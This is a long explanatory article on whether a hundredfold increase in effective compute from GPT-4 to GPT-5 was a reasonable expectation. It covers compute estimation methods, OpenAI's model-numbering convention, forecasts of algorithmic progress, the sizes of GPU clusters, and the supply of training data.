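# Was a hundredfold increase in effective compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 a reasonable expectation, and what could it mean for capabilities?

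## What does "effective compute" mean?

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of data to take in text and produce text. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Between those dates, many people expected GPT-4's successor to have about a hundred times as much "effective compute", which combines the amount of arithmetic in a training run with the efficiency of the training methods. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the expectation can only be checked using outside estimates. People have also used the hundredfold figure for at least three different things, so checking it requires specifying which one is meant.

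### How training works and how researchers count it

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, according to Our World in Data. A rule of thumb for most language models is that the total training FLOP equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure OpenAI reported.

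The first and traditionally by far the largest stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had trained GPT-2 "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text.

Everything after that is post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For years this stage used very little compute, so a count of pre-training compute covers practically all the training compute for models of that period. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, took only about 1.65% more compute than GPT-3, according to the database *Compute-intensive models*.

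Reasoning models made post-training matter more. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Reasoning models also use a lot of inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers. They may outscore a model that answers at once, and the difference in scores then reflects both the training and the extra working time.

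### The raw compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

Raw training compute is the number of FLOP used in a model's final training run, with no adjustment for better methods. It excludes the experiments a developer runs beforehand.

When a developer publishes no figure, outsiders have to estimate one. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of several thousand AI models. *Estimation*, the database's methods page, describes two main approaches. One is to count operations from the model's size and data, as in the GPT-3 example above. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (typically 30% to 50% in large runs).

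Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 comes from the hardware. The database lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At a third of that speed, they would take a little over three months to reach the central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Release | Estimated raw training compute | Uncertainty | Increase on the model before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | Large; could be more than ten times too high | – |
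| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Small; OpenAI published it | about 80 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 90% interval: 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ | about 67 times (26 to 140) |

The GPT-2 figure is the least certain in the table. It comes from Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which credits it to Epoch. The total depends on how many times OpenAI passed the training text through the model, which it never disclosed. A commenter on the forum post *GPT-4 predictions* cites Epoch's guess of 3 billion tokens and 100 passes, while the post itself assumes a dataset of 15 billion tokens. With GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, Epoch's guess gives 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, twenty times the 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP that a single pass over 15 billion tokens would take.

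Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* provides a rough cross-check that favours the higher figure. It likens the step from the models of its day to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest models of its day had used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first step is about 4,000-fold. If the second was the same size, GPT-2 used near 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. This isn't independent evidence, since both numbers come from Epoch, but it does show that its researchers were assuming about that much compute for GPT-2.

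The GPT-4 estimate has two very different uncertainty ranges. Epoch's methods page gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a label that formally allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. The interval in the table comes from a calculation specific to GPT-4 and spans a bit more than a factor of two each way. The narrower range is the better guide if the secondhand reports about OpenAI's hardware, which OpenAI has not confirmed, are roughly right.

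### From raw to effective compute

Two training runs with the same FLOP count can produce very different models, because developers find better network designs, filter their text more carefully, or choose a better balance between model size and amount of data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that the improved balance other researchers published in 2022 by itself cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

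Effective compute puts such savings on the same scale as hardware:

E = C × A

C is the raw compute in FLOP. A is an efficiency multiplier, equal to how many times as many FLOP an older reference method would need to reach the same performance. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* cites researchers at Epoch, who define effective compute as the increase in scale "needed to match a given model performance absent innovation". Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, makes the same distinction between "physical FLOP", which chips carry out, and "effective FLOP", which also reflect progress in algorithms.

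Suppose a developer trains a new model with 5 times GPT-4's FLOP, about 1.05 × 10²⁶, and with methods 20 times as efficient as GPT-4's. The new model has 5 × 20 = 100 times GPT-4's effective compute, which means that a developer using GPT-4's methods would need 100 times GPT-4's FLOP to train a model as good. People in the field often express these increases in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that they can add them instead of multiplying. Here, about 0.7 from the additional FLOP plus 1.3 from the better methods makes 2. The same hundredfold increase could come from 50 times the FLOP and methods twice as efficient, or from twice the FLOP and methods 50 times as efficient, though these projects would differ greatly in their cost and in the work needed to build them.

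Where does A come from? Ho and colleagues got theirs by fitting a curve to some 230 published language models. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L₀ is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" versions, N·e^(gt) and D·e^(ht), where t is the publication date in years from some starting point and g and h are fitted rates. Raw compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6ND·e^((g+h)t), and the multiplier A is e^((g+h)t).

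In this approach, A depends only on the date, so two models from the same month get the same multiplier, however well or badly each was developed. That is fine for describing a trend across a decade (by their estimate, compute requirements halved roughly every eight months), but it is a weak basis for a claim about a single model such as GPT-5.

### Why nobody observes it directly

Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could count the FLOP in a training run, but not its effective compute, which refers to a run that never happened. To confirm a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, a developer would have to train a model with 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP using OpenAI's unpublished methods from 2022 and 2023 and see whether it matched the new model, but no developer with that much hardware would use it on outdated methods.

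The experiment is much cheaper the other way round, by rebuilding an old model with new methods. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, of Epoch, says that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy produced a model equivalent to GPT-2 for about $700, compared with his estimate of around $100,000 for the original. The cost in dollars fell by a factor of more than 140, but some of that presumably comes from cheaper computing, which belongs in neither C nor A. The result also concerns a model of GPT-2's size, which used thousands of times less training compute than GPT-4.

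Compute can also be estimated indirectly from test scores. For models whose developers gave too little detail, Epoch AI estimated how much compute comparable models of known size had needed to get the same scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Epoch's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* reports that, for models whose compute is known, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the larger misses was DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. Some of that gap may be noise. But if DeepSeek's methods were better than those of the comparison models, then 4.6 × 10²⁴ is a fair estimate of its *effective* compute by their standard. A figure inferred from test scores already includes some efficiency gains, so multiplying it by A would count them twice. Epoch did not try the method on reasoning models such as o1, because their extra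 inference compute also raises their scores.

Even a perfect experiment would not give one number for A, because the multiplier depends on how performance is measured. Adding a lot of computer code to the training text may halve the compute needed for a given programming score but save none on a history test. Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, using Wikipedia articles and an older collection called Penn Treebank. They left out post-training improvements and techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step. *From GPT-4 to AGI* also counts such gains separately from effective compute, calling them "unhobbling". A comparison of finished products includes these gains in A and so gives a larger multiplier. Some abilities have no finite multiplier because the older model could not gain them with any amount of extra compute. GPT-3, for instance, could not have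 learned to describe a photograph, since it took only text as input.

The multiplier also depends on the scale of the comparison. Ho and colleagues estimated the multiplier for the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model, relative to earlier designs. They got 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and 6.6 at 10²² FLOP. Those estimates are close, but they also note that some older designs can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales, which would put its multiplier below one. They are wary of their own trend for a related reason. Extended over 2014 to 2023, it implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but they saw no gain of even 10,000 times in their data.

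The choice of reference method affects the ratio between GPT-5's and GPT-4's effective compute because the multiplier for each improvement varies with scale and with the test. If the multipliers were fixed, switching the reference from GPT-4's methods to GPT-2's would rescale both models equally and leave the ratio unchanged. Hardly anyone who writes "a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute" specifies the older method, the test and the scale, and the phrase has no definite value without all three.

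### Three readings of "a hundred times GPT-4"

The most literal reading is a hundred times GPT-4's raw compute, without counting better methods. Based on Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4, that means a final training run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though uncertainty about GPT-4 gives a range of 8 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁷. If a developer reached this level and also had methods 20 times as efficient as GPT-4's, effective compute would increase 2,000-fold.

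A hundredfold increase in effective compute is therefore easier to achieve than the same increase in raw compute whenever methods have improved, but it is harder to verify. The run in the earlier example used 5 times the FLOP with 20 times the efficiency, so it meets the effective-compute target but falls short of the raw-compute target by a factor of 20.

"A hundred times more powerful", or the same phrase with "performance" in it, has no defined unit. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as 86%, and no model can score a hundred times that. A hundredfold cut in errors, from 14% to 0.14%, is possible on paper, but it is a different claim. The same page includes one measure that would allow a hundredfold comparison, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a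 stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4's is 5 minutes 22 seconds, so a model a hundred times as good by this measure would manage tasks of about nine hours. People can test that claim, but it is about task length, and no definition ties it to a hundredfold increase in compute of either kind.

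## Why did people expect a hundredfold jump?

The hundredfold figure came partly from how OpenAI numbered its models, partly from a slide an OpenAI executive showed in Japan in September 2024, and partly from forecasts that extrapolated past growth in compute and efficiency. The forecasters specified what they expected to grow, but people at OpenAI mostly gave a multiple without saying what it measured, so readers made their own assumptions.

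### OpenAI's numbering convention

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the convention to students at the University of Tokyo on 3 February 2025. He said OpenAI "used to be in a paradigm where we only did pretraining", and each GPT number then was "very close to 100x" the one before. He said the company had internally got to "maybe like a 4.5". The university's account, *UTokyo hosts OpenAI’s Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025), omits this remark, and the wording comes from clips that people posted online.

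OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team gave the same account in a company video, which Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* covered in mid-April 2025. One speaker said that OpenAI had used "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment".

Neither remark includes a unit, but raw compute fits best. Outside estimates put GPT-3 at about 80 times GPT-2's raw compute and GPT-4 at about 67 times GPT-3's, both a little under a hundred. The steps in effective compute were probably less even. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that better algorithms contributed one to two orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He also described the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as basically a simple scale-up, which would put nearly all of those gains between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Adding them to his 1.5 to 2 orders of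 magnitude of raw compute for that step gives 2.5 to 4, or about 300 to 10,000 times.

If that is roughly right, a GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's *effective* compute would have been a smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Someone who applied "100x per number" to effective compute would have wrongly expected the two steps to be the same size.

Some analysts treated the convention as a rule about raw compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimates GPT-4's pre-training compute in three ways. The first uses reports about the model's size and training data, and the second uses reports about the hardware. Both give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The third multiplies GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP by 100, which gives 3 × 10²⁵. The final estimate is in between, at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Because the third method assumes a hundredfold step, it can't count as evidence for one. The other two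 methods imply a step of about 70.

The convention also has to cover half-numbers, since OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If the numbers follow orders of magnitude, half a step is a factor of ten, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. Taking the midpoint between 1 and 100 would instead make it about 50. The GPT-4.5 team seems to have meant ten. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, gives the project's aim as a model "10 times smarter than GPT-4". It also says the speakers discussed whether OpenAI could get to "GPT 5.5" with what it already knew, which by the convention would mean a thousand times GPT-4. But "smarter" has no unit, so the team's stated aim falls under the loosest of the three readings, even if the underlying plan was about compute.

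Altman described the convention in the past tense, six months before GPT-5 came out. He told the students that reasoning models, though much smaller, were reaching scores on many benchmarks that OpenAI would once have expected only from a GPT-6. (By the convention, a GPT-6 would have 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.) He added that the new method improves a model only in some respects.

Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built with the pre-training approach behind ChatGPT. Altman had also published a roadmap for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which Nolan (2025) described in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* as part of a plan to unify the company's models. So within a month of Altman's talk in Tokyo, people had good reason to doubt that the convention would apply to GPT-5. Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 had used less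 training compute than GPT-4.5, which breaks the convention if it refers to raw compute.

In the same talk, Altman also said that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, would have about 100 times the computing power of the company's current computer. That figure describes hardware capacity, which a developer divides among many training runs, experiments and users, not the size of any one model's training run.

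### The "GPT Next" slide

Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI Japan, showed his slide at the KDDI Summit, a business conference, in early September 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024), it was titled "OpenAI Vision" and had a bar chart comparing the performance of GPT-3, GPT-4 and a future model called "GPT Next", with GPT Next far ahead. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's lead Japan exec teases 'GPT Next'* lists the dates on the slide: 2021 for the GPT-3 era, 2023 for the GPT-4 era, 2024 for GPT Next, and "202x" for later models. It also quotes Nagasaki, in machine translation, as saying that GPT Next "will evolve nearly 100 times based on past achievements". The phrase "past achievements" suggests that he was extending the numbering convention rather than reporting a measurement of a particular model.

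News reports on the slide gave his figure at least three different meanings. The Decoder wrote that performance would increase by a factor of 100. DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about “GPT Next”* (2024) put "100x more processing power" in its summary, which means raw compute, but conceded in the text that it was "nearly impossible to tell what exactly Nagasaki is quantifying". Telecomlive's *OpenAI Japan CEO opens up about GPT-Next* described the model as "100 times more powerful" and credited better architecture instead of a vast amount of computing resources. That is closer to effective compute, although the site attributes the claim only to unnamed reports.

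The Decoder reports that at Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had shown a chart similar to Nagasaki's. It suggested that OpenAI would have a much more powerful model by the end of that year. In the same month, an OpenAI researcher at the Viva Technology festival in Paris also spoke of a "GPT Next" for 2024 and ranked it well above GPT-4.

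A few days after Nagasaki's talk, an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Mashable that "GPT Next" was just a placeholder name. The spokesperson said the slide and graph did not show OpenAI's real timeline and were only meant to illustrate how much stronger models might become over time. The Decoder called this "a bit naive", since OpenAI, its Japanese branch and Microsoft had all presented comparable timelines within a few months.

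Three similar presentations are fair evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft expected a large new model around the end of 2024, but very weak evidence that they expected a hundredfold increase by any measure, because a bar chart with no unit doesn't support a specific multiple.

Later events make the hundredfold figure look even weaker. The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that a model internally named Orion could become GPT-4's successor, and thus "GPT Next". Orion turned out to be GPT-4.5, whose team was aiming for a factor of ten.

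### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 argument was much more explicit than anything OpenAI had said in public. He sorted AI progress into three categories, estimated a yearly rate for two of them, and extended those rates to the end of 2027.

The first category is raw compute. For about fifteen years, the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year. Aschenbrenner thought a further hundredfold increase by the end of 2027 was very likely, using a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought a thousandfold increase by then was plausible.

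Next he counted algorithmic efficiency, also at half an order of magnitude a year. His best data came from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet fell by about half an order of magnitude a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months, or 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the language estimate has wider error bars and misses some recent gains, since the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

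He also used OpenAI's prices as a check on the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4:

1. When a developer balances model size and training data well, the number of parameters grows by half as many orders of magnitude as effective training compute.
2. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so an increase of, say, four orders of magnitude in effective compute should raise the running cost by two.
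3. At release, GPT-4 cost about the same to use as GPT-3 had at its own release.
4. Better algorithms must therefore have cancelled the expected rise in cost, which means they supplied about half of the increase in effective compute.

Aschenbrenner called this calculation naive. Some improvements make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, and others do the reverse. A price also includes a profit margin, which OpenAI could have changed between the two releases. The result is compatible with an even split between hardware and algorithms, but it doesn't measure the split.

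His remaining category is "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. In the research behind InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. Aschenbrenner estimated that step-by-step reasoning helps on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. He also cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On a set of longer tasks, success rose from 5% with the base GPT-4 model to 20% with the version OpenAI released, and to nearly 40% with later post-training and tools. He thought these gains were about as large as those from compute or algorithms, but found them hard to put on the same scale and left them out of his total.

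The total without unhobbling was three to six orders of magnitude over the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five, or 100,000 times. As an illustration, he supposed that GPT-4 had taken three months to train and calculated that a leading company in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute. (Three months is about 130,000 minutes.)

Four years at one order of magnitude a year would give four orders of magnitude, one short of five. Part of the difference may be that the time from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 is closer to five years than to four. His more optimistic figure for raw compute would also close the gap.

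This forecast gave a rate but no multiple for the model that OpenAI would eventually call GPT-5, so anyone who wanted a figure for GPT-5 had to assume a release date. It is the only claim behind the hundredfold expectation that is explicitly about effective compute.

### What the trends implied for August 2025

GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. At one order of magnitude a year, effective compute would have grown by 10^2.4, or about 250 times, in that period. Half of those orders of magnitude would have come from raw compute and half from algorithms, so raw compute would have grown only 16 times, to a training run of about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On this trend, effective compute would have reached a hundred times GPT-4's in March 2025, five months before GPT-5.

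Raw compute may have been growing faster than Aschenbrenner's 3.2 times a year. Forecasters at the time also used rates of four to five times a year. That is consistent with OpenAI's most recent step, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when compute grew 67-fold in 34 months, or about 4.5 times a year.

| What grows | Yearly rate | Growth over 2.4 years | Time to reach 100 times | Date, counting from March 2023 | Growth over 3 years |
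|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10 times | 250 times | 2.0 years | March 2025 | 1,000 times |
| Raw compute, Aschenbrenner's rate | 3.2 times | 16 times | 4.0 years | March 2027 | 32 times |
| Raw compute, faster rate | 4 times | 28 times | 3.3 years | July 2026 | 64 times |
| Raw compute, fastest rate | 5 times | 48 times | 2.9 years | January 2026 | 125 times |

Counting from GPT-4's release, none of the growth rates for raw compute reaches a hundredfold increase by August 2025. A hundredfold increase in raw compute meant a training run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have required OpenAI to beat the trend by a factor of two to six. Effective compute could have fallen short of the trend by a factor of 2.5 and still grown a hundredfold. So if the trends held, a hundredfold increase was a reasonable expectation for effective compute and an optimistic one for raw compute. This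 comparison doesn't address whether anyone could have obtained the chips, money and data for a run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The increase in effective compute depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner estimates algorithmic gains of one to three orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, or 0.25 to 0.75 a year over his four-year period. Adding his estimate of half an order of magnitude a year for raw compute gives 0.75 to 1.25 a year, or an increase of about 60 to 1,000 times over 2.4 years. A hundredfold increase falls within that range, towards the low end.

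The expected increase also depends on when GPT-4's pre-training finished. Aschenbrenner notes that OpenAI has said it finished in 2022. If it finished in August, GPT-5 came out three years later, in August 2025, and the last column of the table applies. The effective compute trend then gives a 1,000-fold increase, and raw compute grows more than a hundredfold at the fastest rate. If it finished in December, the interval is about 2.6 years, and the effective compute trend gives an increase of about 400-fold.

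There is a reason to count progress from an earlier date, at least for algorithms. GPT-4 could only contain methods that OpenAI had when it trained the model, so improvements from late 2022 count towards its successor. Aschenbrenner makes this adjustment for the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he notes might contain only about two years of algorithmic progress, partly because GPT-4's training finished well before its release. The months he subtracts from that period count towards the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

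But counting from the end of one model's training to the *release* of the next overstates the interval, because GPT-5's training also finished before its release. If the delay between training and release was the same for both models, the interval is still 2.4 years. If the delay was seven months for GPT-4 and only three for GPT-5, the interval is about 2.7 years, which gives an increase of roughly 500 times in effective compute and 42 to 77 times in raw compute at the two faster rates. OpenAI hasn't said when GPT-5's training ended, so the exact figure is unknown. But with any plausible date, the trend in effective compute gives more than a hundredfold increase, while the trends in raw compute give less.

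### Objections to the reasoning

The numbering convention describes only three steps, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which are too few to establish a rule. Two of them also depend on an estimate of GPT-2's compute that could be more than ten times too high. If GPT-2 used only 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, GPT-3 used more than 2,000 times as much, and the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2 was proportionally smaller than estimated. Outside OpenAI, only the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is known to within a factor of two or three.

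The best reply is that Altman knows OpenAI's real figures and that OpenAI chooses the names. If OpenAI wants each whole number to mean a hundredfold increase, it can hold a name back until it has enough compute. The convention is therefore decent evidence of what "GPT-5" once meant inside OpenAI, but not of when such a model would arrive, and OpenAI could drop the convention at any time.

Critics can also point out that compute grew more slowly after GPT-3. GPT-3 came out only 15 months after GPT-2, with about 80 times the compute, a rate of roughly 30 times a year. Aschenbrenner himself attributes this to an "overhang". GPT-2 was a fairly small experiment, so OpenAI could scale up quickly by using an entire data centre that it had not needed before. A developer can use up such an overhang only once. For GPT-4, OpenAI had to build a much larger cluster, and growth dropped to about 4.5 times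 a year. At that rate, another hundredfold increase would take about three years, until around April 2026.

The objection is a good one against anyone who expected GPT-5 to follow as quickly as GPT-3 did. It has little force against Aschenbrenner's estimate, because he takes his growth rate for raw compute from the fifteen-year trend, which is slower than the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He does accept a broader version of the objection, that most of this decade's growth is a one-time gain, since spending cannot keep multiplying and designers can specialise chips for AI only so far. But he expected the slowdown to come after 2027.

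The most common complaint about the count is that it mixes unlike quantities. Critics asked what the orders of magnitude measured, and argued that the unit existed only within Aschenbrenner's narrative. Defenders replied that each category is defined in terms of compute, as the FLOP spent, the FLOP saved by a better algorithm, or the extra FLOP needed to match the improvement from a given piece of unhobbling. They conceded that the definition for unhobbling is vague in practice.

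The defenders are right about raw compute. Their case for the algorithmic half is weaker, since the best data behind it are about recognising photographs. The critics are largely right about unhobbling. If a hundredfold gain in human preference ratings counted as effective compute, training on human feedback alone would deliver the whole expected jump, without any additional pre-training.

The boundaries between the categories are also loose. Aschenbrenner lists the ability to take in longer texts under unhobbling, but describes it as "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", which would put it under algorithms. This matters for the GPT-5 forecast because the 250-fold figure leaves unhobbling out. His examples of unhobbling include teaching a model, perhaps with some reinforcement learning, to plan, correct its own errors and work on a problem for longer. That closely matches the reasoning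 models OpenAI began releasing later in 2024, so anyone who compares GPT-5 with the forecast has to decide whether to count the gains from that training.

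## Could a training run a hundred times larger have been built by 2025?

A hundredfold jump in raw compute required 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest cluster in the world in early 2025 could have done about a third of that in 100 days. Longer runs, lower-precision arithmetic or several linked sites could in theory have reached the full amount, but no single site could do so in 100 days until March 2026.

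### Counting the chips

The hardware method behind the GPT-4 estimate also shows how many chips a larger run needs:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The standard chip for large runs in 2024 was Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual precision for training at the time. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation (the share of top speed reached in practice) for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

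100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 16 times GPT-4's estimated compute. A training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, completed in the same 100 days, would need six times as many chips, or about 608,000. Because the estimate of GPT-4's compute is uncertain, the number could be anywhere from 240,000 to 1.3 million.

The 40% utilisation is an assumption, but it fits a run whose details are public. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At 40%, the formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch AI uses for that model.

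### What it would have cost

In its August 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and its peak power demand at 1,700 watts, including networking and cooling. So 608,000 chips would have cost about $18 billion and needed slightly more than 1 GW of power. All the AI data centres in North America had about 3 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2023.

Renting would have been much cheaper than buying, because the run takes only 100 days. It uses 1.46 billion chip-hours, so each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds about $1.5 billion to the cost. An owner's costs give a rough floor for the rent. Spread over an assumed four-year life, a $30,000 chip costs 86 cents an hour, and electricity at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch reports for data centres adds another 15 cents. The total is about $1 an hour per chip, or $1.5 billion for the run, before networking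 equipment, buildings, staff or profit.

A large technology company could have paid this, but someone would first have had to build the cluster. The chips alone would have cost $18 billion, about two and a half times as much as the most expensive cluster of the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, that cluster was Colossus, built in Tennessee by Elon Musk's company xAI, with over $7 billion of hardware as of June 2025. It drew 280 MW and relied on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power.

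### The clusters that existed

xAI's Colossus cluster opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Fortune (2024) reported that this was more than in any other single cluster, and quoted Musk as saying that the project took 122 days. xAI doubled the cluster by February 2025.

The sizes below come from Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, except the last, which comes from its *Colossus 2*. Epoch measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. The last two columns use the formula above, assuming every chip at the site works on one run at 40% utilisation.

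| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of GPT-4's compute in 100 days | Days needed for 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 16 | 608 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 33 | 304 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 49 | 203 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 61 | 164 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | 77 | 129 |
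| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 690,000 | 114 | 88 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1,112,000 | 183 | 55 |

Lee (2025) made a similar calculation for Fairwater Atlanta in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. He estimated that the data center could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, a little more than the 61 in the table.

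A model released in August 2025 had to finish training earlier, so February 2025 is probably the most relevant row. The largest site then was too small by a factor of three. People who followed the hardware could have expected this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months. At that rate, the largest site would grow from 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 to 608,000 in late April 2026, about a month after New Carlisle actually passed that size.

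A developer could have tried to reach a hundredfold increase by training for longer. If xAI had used all of Colossus without a break from its opening until the end of June 2025, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 71 times GPT-4's compute. That run would have lasted ten months, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, because a developer who waits can use better chips and methods from the start.

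Another option is to train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. With the full doubling, the ten-month run on Colossus would have reached about 140 times GPT-4's compute. So a hundredfold run was just about physically possible by mid-2025, provided that xAI gave its entire cluster to one model for most of a year and that a run of unprecedented size worked at low precision on the first attempt.

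The remaining option was to link several sites. The world had enough chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google alone had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, and Meta planned to have 600,000 by the end of that year. But these figures cover each company's whole fleet, which was also needed for running products and for research. Epoch AI estimates that AI power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. At that split, a company would need around 1.8 million H100-equivalents to fit a hundredfold run into its training share.

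The same site records give a rough estimate of OpenAI's compute. In March 2025, the sites that Epoch AI lists with OpenAI as a user held about 208,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 34 times GPT-4's compute in 100 days. By mid-October they held about 860,000, enough for 140 times. OpenAI shared some of these sites with Microsoft, and Epoch's records are incomplete, covering an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Still, most of this hardware came online just after GPT-5's release, too late to train it.

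### Was there enough text?

A larger model also needs more text. In compute-optimal training, a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data to get the lowest prediction error. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens (D) per parameter (N). Raw compute is about 6ND, which is 0.3D² under this rule, so a hundred times the compute takes ten times the text. For 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rule gives a model of 4.2 trillion parameters trained on 84 trillion tokens, compared with 8.4 trillion tokens for a run of GPT-4's size.

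The largest known training sets in August 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion after duplicates were removed, although existing collections such as Common Crawl held closer to 100 trillion. Much of the web is junk, and the filtering used to create FineWeb, a collection of web text, removed about 85% of the starting material. If the same share of the indexed web is useless, about 75 trillion tokens remain, slightly fewer than the 84 trillion needed. Removing the same share from the existing collections would leave only about 15 trillion.

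The simplest remedy is to use the text more than once. A developer with 15 trillion good tokens would need five to six passes to reach 84 trillion. Each pass helps less than the one before, so the run would be somewhat less efficient. Epoch's most generous scenario for 2030 assumes ten passes. Images and video could add the equivalent of roughly 400 trillion tokens if, as Epoch guesses, an image or a second of video is equivalent to 22 tokens. The plausible range for that figure is 2 to 290, and nobody knows how much so much video would improve a model's reasoning.

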